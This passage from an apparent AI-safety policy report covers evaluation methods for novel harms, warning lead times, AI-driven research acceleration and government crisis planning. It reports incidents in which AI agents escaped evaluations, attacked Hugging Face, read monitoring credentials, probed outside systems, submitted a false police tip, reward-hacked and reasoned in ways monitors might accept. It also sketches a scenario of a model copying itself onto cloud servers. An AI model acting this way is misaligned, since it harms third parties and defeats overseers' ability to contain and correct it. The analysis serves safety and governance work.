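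Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. They wrote 18 rubrics, most of which grade how much a question demands of one ability or field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, natural science or understanding what other people believe. Each rubric is a scale from 0 to "5 or above". A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers gave the same questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. They count a question at a given level only if it demands no more than that level on every other scale, so that other difficulties don't distort the result.

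If a task demands level 4 in logical reasoning and level 1 in everything else, a model whose reasoning ability is 2 will probably fail, and its profile shows that it falls short on reasoning. Most real tasks make several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a small statistical program for each model. The program estimates the model's chance of success from a question's grades and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

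They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to judge each question from its text and with a simpler program that used only a numerical summary of the words. The table gives the chance that each predictor ranks a question the tested model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the questions came from | Ability scales | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of the words |
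|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar material, which is what matters for a new danger. However, the predictions were less accurate for models that could reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Models have improved greatly since o1, so the shortage would be worse today unless someone adds harder questions.

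The method takes little compute once the questions have grades. Training the program takes 4 seconds per model on a laptop's processor, while the fine-tuned predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. Running each new model on the questions takes more compute than training the program, but a smaller set of questions gives almost the same profiles.

The scales could help most with novel harms that involve new routes or new combinations. Someone who thinks of a dangerous task could grade its demands and estimate whether a model can do it, without running a test that might be a crime. A predictor that ranks one pair in four in the wrong order is too inaccurate to show whether a model is safe, but it could help testers choose which tasks to examine properly.

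In the profiles, models trained to reason at length did better at mathematics and logic. Zhou and colleagues were surprised that these models also did better at questions about what other people think and intend. This finding is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it. Still, a list of known dangers might miss a side effect like this, and it could matter for manipulation.

Another result was that a test's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. One civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also depends heavily on several other abilities, and three tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* partly attributes the long dispute over whether AI can reason to this problem, because the two sides cited tests that required very different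 levels of the same abilities. Tests for dangerous abilities could have the same flaw. A model might fail a virology test because each question combines many small tasks, but still help someone who asks about one step at a time.

The scales can measure only the kinds of ability for which someone wrote a rubric. The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, presents this as a deliberate choice to define a moderate number of basic abilities beforehand instead of trying to discover all of them afterwards. The set leaves out robotics and contains few tasks that require a model to act and adapt over many steps, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

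### One model explores another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, do not fix the abilities in advance. They have one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another. Each round has five steps:

1. The scientist reads a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
2. It checks the proposal for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty.
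3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and drops it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. The model under test attempts the task several times.
5. A program or another model scores the answers, and the result goes into an archive as an ability or a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, for example, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Lu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.10 per task, so the run cost roughly $130 if that figure covers only the tasks they kept, or roughly $500 if it covers every proposal.

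Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and they usually agreed with the automatic judge's scores. Those scores were slightly too high, and they matched human judgments least on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness when looking for unlisted harms, because a new and dangerous ability would probably show up on difficult tasks first.

The results depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tasks and GPT-4o remained the model under test, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as with the previous scientist. Some were much stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echo. Repeated runs with one scientist produced similar collections, which makes it easier to compare models but also suggests that rerunning the same scientist will not reveal what it missed.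 Lu and colleagues recommend using several different scientists.

Every task was a single text exchange, so the method as tested could not have found an ability that depends on tools or days of work. The surprises Lu and colleagues highlight are also harmless. They recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests, not instead of them, which seems right.

### Expert probing and automated audits

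A model that records a task as "chemistry, solved" may fail to flag alarming chemistry that a specialist might recognize. In open-ended probing, specialists explore a model without a fixed list of questions, follow up on whatever surprises them, and turn the worrying discoveries into tests that others can repeat.

The EU code gives an idea of how much work this takes. It suggests that testers have a doctorate, three years of relevant work or something comparable, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks. Five specialists working full time for 20 days would spend about 800 hours on a single subject. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after its predecessor, so one 20-day round of probing would take up two-fifths of the working days between releases.

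The specialists who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated how much time the model saved them, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. But they were examining biological and chemical weapons, which were already listed as dangers, so their results are little evidence of how often experts would find an unlisted one. Experts are also best at spotting dangers in their own field, so a virologist could easily miss a new way to manipulate a stock market.

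In automated auditing, an AI model takes the interviewer's place. It sets up a situation, plays the user over many turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another model scores the transcripts. These audits mostly examine how a model tends to behave, so they are better suited to finding a new route to a known harm than a new ability. For example, an audit might reveal that an agent attacks an outside company to find out how its work will be graded. Similarly, Lu and colleagues say that automated red-teaming widens existing safety checks but cannot create the new tasks that might reveal completely unknown abilities. In 2025, Song and colleagues still listed adaptive automated evaluations as a subject for future research.

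Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that the model's awareness of being tested often affected its choices, which limits what audits can show. The main resource audits require is probably human attention. If an auditor produced 10,000 transcripts and the scoring model flagged 2%, people would have 200 long conversations to read. The scoring model may also miss conduct that nobody thought to describe.

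### Outside assessors inside the companies

People who work inside a company see things that no test records, such as an odd result nobody followed up or an unplanned use of the model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

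Both arrangements are too recent to show whether they find dangers that other methods miss. They mainly require experts, who are scarce, and METR is already supplying assessors to both companies. The agreed scope could hinder the search for novel harms, because assessors who are there to study one kind of risk might notice a strange ability in another field and have no right to investigate it. Employee-like access seems better suited to finding such harms, because it lets people follow up on what they notice.

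### Estimating what remains unseen

Testers who search this widely need some idea of how much they are still missing. A rule that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking gives a simple estimate:

chance that the next probe finds a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of probes.

In a made-up example, testers run 2,000 probes, each of which reveals one kind of ability, and 60 kinds turn up exactly once. The chance that the next probe reveals a new kind is about 60/2,000, or 3%. This is because any of the 2,000 probes could equally well have come last, and 60 of them would then have revealed a new kind, since no other probe found the same one. The testers should expect about three new kinds in the next 100 probes.

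A figure of 3% doesn't show that the remaining risk is small, because it doesn't measure severity. The rule counts a new style of poetry and a new way to make a toxin as one kind each, so the estimate can be accurate even when testers have missed a serious danger.

The estimate also covers only abilities that the probes can elicit. An ability that needs tools cannot appear in text-only probes, so it adds nothing to the 60. Rare abilities can also go undetected in 2,000 probes, just as rare failures can be missed in thousands of trials.

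Even the 3% estimate depends on how finely the testers sort their findings. If they split broad kinds into narrower ones, more kinds will have appeared only once. With 300 such kinds instead of 60, the same 2,000 probes would give an estimate of 15%.

Lu and colleagues report a similar-looking figure. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so they conclude that they had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities. The Good-Turing rule assumes that each probe is an independent draw from the same source, so it does not apply to their search, in which the scientist read earlier tasks and tried to propose something different. The 20% shows that there was more to find, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

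Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of ability both have missed. Suppose one search finds 100 kinds, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40% of what the first found. If it also found 40% of all the kinds that exist, the total is 200, and the two searches together missed 60. This estimate assumes that the searches miss things independently. Two language models trained on much the same text probably overlook many of the same kinds, which would make the true number missing higher.

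### Which abilities matter

Even if the search succeeds and a developer has a list of 1,330 things its model can do, the list may not help much. Nearly every ability on it has harmless uses, and nothing marks the dangerous ones. To pick them out, someone has to imagine a harm, and the search was needed because people had failed to do that.

The history of CFCs supports the sceptic, because scientists measured the precursor of a harm without recognising it as one. CFCs were known to be chemically stable, which was one of the reasons they made good coolants. That stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and he and his colleagues concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard.

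The best reply comes from the same history. Molina and Rowland started from Lovelock's measurements and asked what eventually happened to the gas, rather than trying to think of everything that might go wrong with refrigerators. The measurements gave them a question they could answer. Similarly, "What could someone do with a model that has this capability?" is much easier to answer than "What could go wrong with AI?"

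Developers could also use surprising results to choose which abilities to study closely. They could use general scales to predict how well a model should do on each task, then send specialists the tasks on which it did far better than predicted. The most surprising 5% of 1,330 tasks would be about 67, which a small group could discuss in a few days. This method would miss an ability that improved as expected but became good enough to do damage. Sorting tasks by their resemblance to known dangers would catch some of those abilities but discard anything unfamiliar, so developers would want to use both methods.

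The reply is convincing for new routes and most new combinations. People already want to prevent break-ins and epidemics, so they only have to notice another way for one to happen. The reply is weaker for a harm that nobody has conceived of, because a list of surprising abilities gives people somewhere to start but does not identify the harm. Molina and Rowland realized that CFCs could damage the ozone layer because they studied atmospheric chemistry, which refrigerator makers had no reason to do. AI companies probably employ few people from most of the fields their models could affect, so the list would be most useful if outsiders could read it. Attackers could also use a public list to decide what to try, so companies might have to show the riskiest entries only to vetted specialists.

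## Whether a warning leaves enough time to act

Specialists who spot a dangerous ability can prevent harm only if the lead time is longer than the response time. The lead time does not start until somebody notices the precursor, so slow noticing shortens it. If a sign is visible T days before the harm, a response comes in time only if

T > noticing + interpreting + deciding + acting.

Suppose an AI agent begins probing outside networks 30 days before it does serious damage. A developer that takes 10 days to notice the probing, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide what to do and 10 to act will finish five days too late. If it noticed in 3 days instead of 10, it would finish two days before the damage.

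Several incidents in 2026 give real figures for these delays.

### A month of warning at OpenAI

OpenAI had plenty of time to prevent its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), a summary of the company's technical report, reports that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the evaluation could continue. The breach followed less than four weeks later.

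In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A developer that waits for the harm to start may therefore have only hours to respond, and may be relying on tools that the agents can already reach.

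Stopping an evaluation takes hours at most, so OpenAI's staff had far more time than they needed to respond, but they misjudged the warning. The company later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it added that this was hindsight. It also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards during training for exploiting their environment instead of doing the task as intended, and that nobody had acted on this sign.

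OpenAI was still working out how to interpret the breach long after it happened. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. The two interpretations call for different responses, because closing the security gap the agents used does not change a model's tendency to look for another.

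The decision in June is easier to understand given how many odd events a developer sees. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. Reviewing 20,000 incidents at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 working weeks, and ten minutes is probably not enough to tell a harmless oddity from the start of a break-in.

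### Two and a half hours to stop a run

By September, OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to an outside chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in 3 minutes later, but they took another two and a half hours to end the run, according to the Chinese press report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). Nearly 90% of the delay therefore came after people knew about the problem.

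The run should have stopped automatically, but did not. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, adds that staff were confused about whether to pause it. OpenAI also found earlier attempts that its monitoring had not flagged correctly. The 15-minute delay is for an attempt that the system caught, so it understates how long OpenAI took to notice attempts overall.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in three months. On 18 November, OpenAI described a new system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Because the system acts after someone gives the order, it would have shortened only the part of the September delay that followed the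 staff's decision.

Under OpenAI's other change, work stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This will sometimes halt a harmless run, but losing some training time is minor compared with another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Automation makes much less sense when the response is expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product that millions of people depend on.

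### Incidents that took months to notice or report

Other organisations often learned of an incident long after it happened. According to 罗, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a system connected to the country's public health insurance in June and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Between July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three in which models had reached real outside systems. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

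In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Companies are slowest to notice actions with no visible effect, because nobody complains about them.

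In July, during a hacking evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests are supposed to provide warnings, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI identified the incident that month, but its analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also covers models that came out in September, so working out why the incident happened probably took at least a month or two. The paper notes that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at that company. The model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and a monitor reading that reasoning could have accepted it.

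| What took time | Incident | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI's agent, 20 September | Up to 15 minutes |
| Noticing and reporting | False police tip, Anthropic | 2 months |
| Telling the affected party | Australian health system, OpenAI | About 3 months |
| Deciding and stopping the run | OpenAI's agent, 20 September | 2.5 hours |
| Stopping after an order | OpenAI's system, announced in November | 35 seconds |
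| Pausing some frontier training | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | About 4 weeks |
| Announcing new safeguards | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | About 4 months |

The time needed to act on a warning ranges from seconds to months, depending on the action. Stopping one run can take seconds, but it only prevents further damage from that run. If several companies already have models with the same tendency, the useful response is better containment everywhere, which takes months even when everyone agrees it is needed.

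### What these events were precursors of

The agents' unauthorised internet access in May was clearly a precursor of the Hugging Face breach, since an informed observer who knew about it would have thought a break-in more likely. The breach was also a warning shot. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company also delayed its Astra model.

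It is harder to say what larger harm the breach might precede. Almost any observer would now think it more likely that agents breaking into systems to finish a task could one day do lasting damage to a hospital or a power grid. The breach is weaker evidence that AI will try to permanently escape human control, because OpenAI traced the agents' actions to attempts to complete hacking evaluations. Observers who think such behaviour grows into a pursuit of power as models improve will see a precursor of catastrophe, while those who expect containment to improve as fast as the models will see an ordinary security failure.

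The false police tip suggests that a more dangerous action could also go unnoticed for two months if it left no obvious trace, though it is almost no evidence about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. None of the incidents was a precursor of a novel harm, because hacking was already on developers' lists of risks.

### The feedback argument

A two-month delay matters more if AI improves faster. In September 2026 a large group of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that lead times could shrink abruptly. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

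The argument starts from the small number of researchers, only thousands, who develop the most advanced AI today. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions more. The copies would build better AI systems, which would do still more research, and years of progress could happen in months or less. In one scenario, a year of advances takes weeks.

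As evidence that this has begun, the paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its internal R&D work in August with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI calls the evidence that this could radically speed up progress preliminary.

Much depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the amount of research it does per month. If each doubling also needs k times as much work as the one before, then

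time for the next doubling = (k / 2) × time for the last one.

With k at 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If the first took 4 months, the next would take 3 and the one after that 2.25, so four doublings would take about 11 months. With k at 2.5, the four doublings would take 4, 5, 6.25 and 7.8 months, or about 23 months in total. Progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research. In this simple model, an intelligence explosion requires k below 2, and nobody has measured k for fully automated research.

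The model assumes that twice as much research labour gives twice as much research, which favours the argument. Many experiments need large amounts of computing power, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips. Olson notes that the paper itself names obstacles including computing constraints, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. The paper considers an explosion far from certain but argues that governments should prepare anyway, because "the window for action may close" once it begins.

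*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement among experts over whether today's use of AI in research is the start of a feedback loop or just a better tool, like spreadsheets replacing paper. The gains from an ordinary tool would level off once everyone used it, whereas a feedback loop would keep increasing the pace of research.

### How much has Anthropic sped up?

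The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for 11 weeks, and used roughly 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR accepted no payment.

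METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's overall judgement was that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

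For the feedback argument, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level, which is a large increase but a little short of a doubling.

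Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, which could just as easily weaken the case as strengthen it. But METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, so at least Anthropic did not choose the published figure of about two.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

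The companies may be at different stages, since they measure progress differently and probably use AI differently in research. But DeepMind's report is evidence against giving too much weight to the amount of code AI writes, because that amount became very large at DeepMind while the index's slope did not change.

### Four months to settle a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was supposed to give early warning. In its public risk report in August, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the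 private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read her METR colleagues' assessment in November and thought Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress, not on observations of current models.

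Almost four months passed between 15 July and that filing. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months, models' time horizons would have roughly doubled while the company and its evaluator worked out what the July evidence meant. The delay does not seem to have caused any harm, and a threshold set well before the danger is meant to allow time for this kind of argument. But this threshold was numerical and METR had unusually good access, so governments interpreting vaguer signs from outside would probably take longer.

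### A three-month evaluation

The feedback argument can be put in terms of a single evaluation. Suppose that evaluators take three months to test a model and write up the results, and that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. During the evaluation, horizons grow by

2^(3 / 3.6) ≈ 1.8 times.

The results are only moderately out of date when they appear. If progress were ten times faster, with a year of advances arriving in about five weeks, the exponent would be ten times as large and horizons would grow about 320-fold. A model that could handle tasks of one working week when the evaluation began would have successors that could handle tasks of six years.

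| Pace of progress | Growth in three months | A horizon of one week becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.8 times | Nearly 2 weeks |
| 2 times faster | 3.2 times | About 3 weeks |
| 5 times faster | 18 times | About 4 months |
| 10 times faster | 320 times | About 6 years |

At the fastest pace, time horizons would double every 11 days, so evaluators would have to finish in about nine days to limit growth during an evaluation to 1.8-fold. METR needs one or two weeks just to estimate a time horizon.

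The 320-fold figure is an extrapolation and should not be taken as a forecast. Waiting time alone could keep it from being reached. If a tenth of a research cycle goes on training runs and experiments that AI cannot shorten, the cycle cannot run more than ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. If the share is a fifth, the limit is five times. Developers could avoid some of the waiting by running smaller experiments, but they would still have to check whether the results held for large models.

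Computing power is another constraint. Part of the current growth in time horizons comes from training and running models on more chips, and automated researchers could not make factories deliver chips ten times as fast. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference. The time horizon also means little at this scale, because nobody can time enough people on six-year tasks to measure it. And a company or government could deliberately slow the process.

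These limits make a tenfold acceleration less likely, but METR has already found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, compared with the company's own past. The current doubling time may include some of that gain, so multiplying METR's result into the table could count that part twice. If the pace doubled again, a three-month evaluation would go from somewhat out of date to badly out of date.

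Defenders could speed up as well. OpenAI's automated monitoring raised its September alert in minutes, and AI can help write tests and read transcripts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that decisions by people and institutions may not accelerate in the same way. Legislators still have to agree, and workers still need time to retrain. Faster progress could also push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or unenforceable, though it might get their attention sooner.

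### Is research automation itself a precursor?

If automated research could cause a sudden jump in capability, measuring how much research is automated might warn of the jump. This approach is attractive for novel harms because faster research would bring many abilities forward together, so forecasters would not need to know which dangerous ability comes next. But each of the available measures has problems.

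Staff surveys are quick but unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not automate research, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

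Code volume is easy to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from several economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but AI can easily write long, repetitive code. Some of his colleagues disagree.

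Experiments should give better evidence, but AI use has made them harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thought developers probably gained more from AI than a year earlier, but could not say how much more. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

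Chan and colleagues propose using many measures together. They treat capability tests and controlled comparisons between people and AI as leading indicators, because these can show that automation is possible before a company adopts it. Other measures would track what companies actually do:

- how researchers divide their time
- how much of the budget goes on computing instead of salaries
- how often AI makes or shapes high-stakes research decisions
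- how often AI systems subvert the research process
- how many errors get past human reviewers.

Several of these indicators together can reveal more than any one alone. If AI were making more of the important decisions while its work contained more undetected errors, people would be losing oversight, which would be worrying even if progress had not sped up. But adding indicators does not always improve forecasts, as M'Hamdi and Jeong found with electronic components, so someone still has to check whether the combination predicts anything.

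Most of this information is private. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. It surprised even well-informed people such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report the more sensitive measures to governments in confidence, which would give officials more time to act without revealing the details to competitors.

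The measures also have to react quickly. METR had about a year of data from the faster period, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A much larger acceleration would stand out sooner, because a month at ten times the old pace would bring ten months of progress. But by then, several of the jumps the measure was meant to warn about might already have happened. Direct measures of automation, such as how researchers spend their time, could change before test scores do.

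It is unknown whether automation figures predict later jumps. Anthropic's figure rose steeply while its progress sped up, which fits such a link, but DeepMind reported a lot of AI-written code without an acceleration. Data from two companies that measure different things cannot establish a false alarm rate. To test the link, each developer could use its automation figures to forecast its pace of progress over the next quarter, record the forecast, and have an outside assessor compare it with a forecast based only on the past trend. A year of testing would produce only four results per company, enough to expose a useless indicator but not to show that a good one could be trusted during an intelligence explosion.

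## Preparing without knowing which harm will come

If a warning may come too late to act on, some preparation has to come before it. Governments usually start by listing the threats they can think of, ranking them by likelihood and impact, and planning for the ones at the top.

An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). When COVID-19 came instead, the plans had not allowed for people passing it on without symptoms, so officials were badly prepared even though they had predicted almost the right threat. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. A novel harm has no track record, so nobody can show that it is likely enough to include.

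Mengesha and colleagues instead propose capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency agencies already use. "Capability" here means a government's ability, not an AI model's. Planners imagine varied crises, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and prioritize abilities that help in many of them.

### From scenarios to abilities

The choice of scenarios can bias a plan. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency-response capabilities concerned terrorism, so the list favoured responses to terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios for their variety, not their likelihood. Their four classes of danger are loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and hacking. Within each class they pick three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of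 control, the features are whether few or many people have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself.

They then describe each government ability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power", and list 65 of them. For every pair of scenario and ability, a rater answers three questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this ability?
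- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores how much the ability would help and how much harm using it would do, each from 1 to 3. A government can then apply its own rule to the scores. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which an ability helps at least partly without severe side effects, while another might count only those in which it changes the outcome.

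No step requires a probability, but the choice of scenarios still implicitly weights the harms. If a library contains twice as many hacking scenarios as biological ones, hacking counts twice as much.

### An escaped model, step by step

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Suppose that one developer has the model, the harm is tangible, and AI has not been improving itself. The ability being rated is a government's power to have the servers shut off. The dates below are made up.

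| Day | Event | Would the power help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer lets the model use its cloud accounts | There is no need for it yet |
| 2 | The model copies itself to servers at one domestic company | The government does not know |
| 5 | The developer notices and tells the government | Yes |
| 8 | Copies are running in six countries | Only in part |
| 20 | The copies break into a hospital network | Very little |

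At each point, the rater asks whether the need exists, whether a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and whether the action would reach its target. All three are first true on day 5, so the rater scores the power as if the government used it then. Using the power would help a great deal. Whether it is indispensable depends on whether the cloud company would switch off the servers voluntarily, so the rater has to write down what they assume the company would do. The side effects depend on how many other customers lose service.

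The rater then identifies day 7 as the last moment before the power becomes much less useful. A government that had prepared nothing would have two days to find a legal basis, reach the right person at the company and issue an order. It probably could not do all this in time, so it needs to arrange the power beforehand. Even this timetable is generous, since Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip.

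The same power would also help against criminals running a stolen model on rented servers. It depends on where the AI runs, not on who started it or why, so it is useful against some harms that are missing from the library.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 against the 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs and require about 9,100 answers and scores from each rater. They treat their results as tentative, and the small number of ratings justifies that caution.

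In most cases, a government could not improvise the ability it needed. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and hacking (36%), where existing institutions can handle part of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of 12 abilities independently had a 95% chance of being ready, there would be a 54% chance that all 12 were ready.

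Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on them before deciding how much risk it will accept. But when the team counted only abilities that would change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

The gaps in Britain's arrangements are easier to check. The risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure, not a possible emergency, and nobody is responsible for deciding which abilities departments would need in an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two low-cost steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking existing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

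The method still relies partly on prediction, because its four classes are dangers that people have already named. Its usefulness for novel harms depends on whether the abilities chosen for these dangers also apply to new ones. Planners could test this by choosing abilities from three of the classes and checking how well those abilities cover the fourth.

### Tripwires and safety margins

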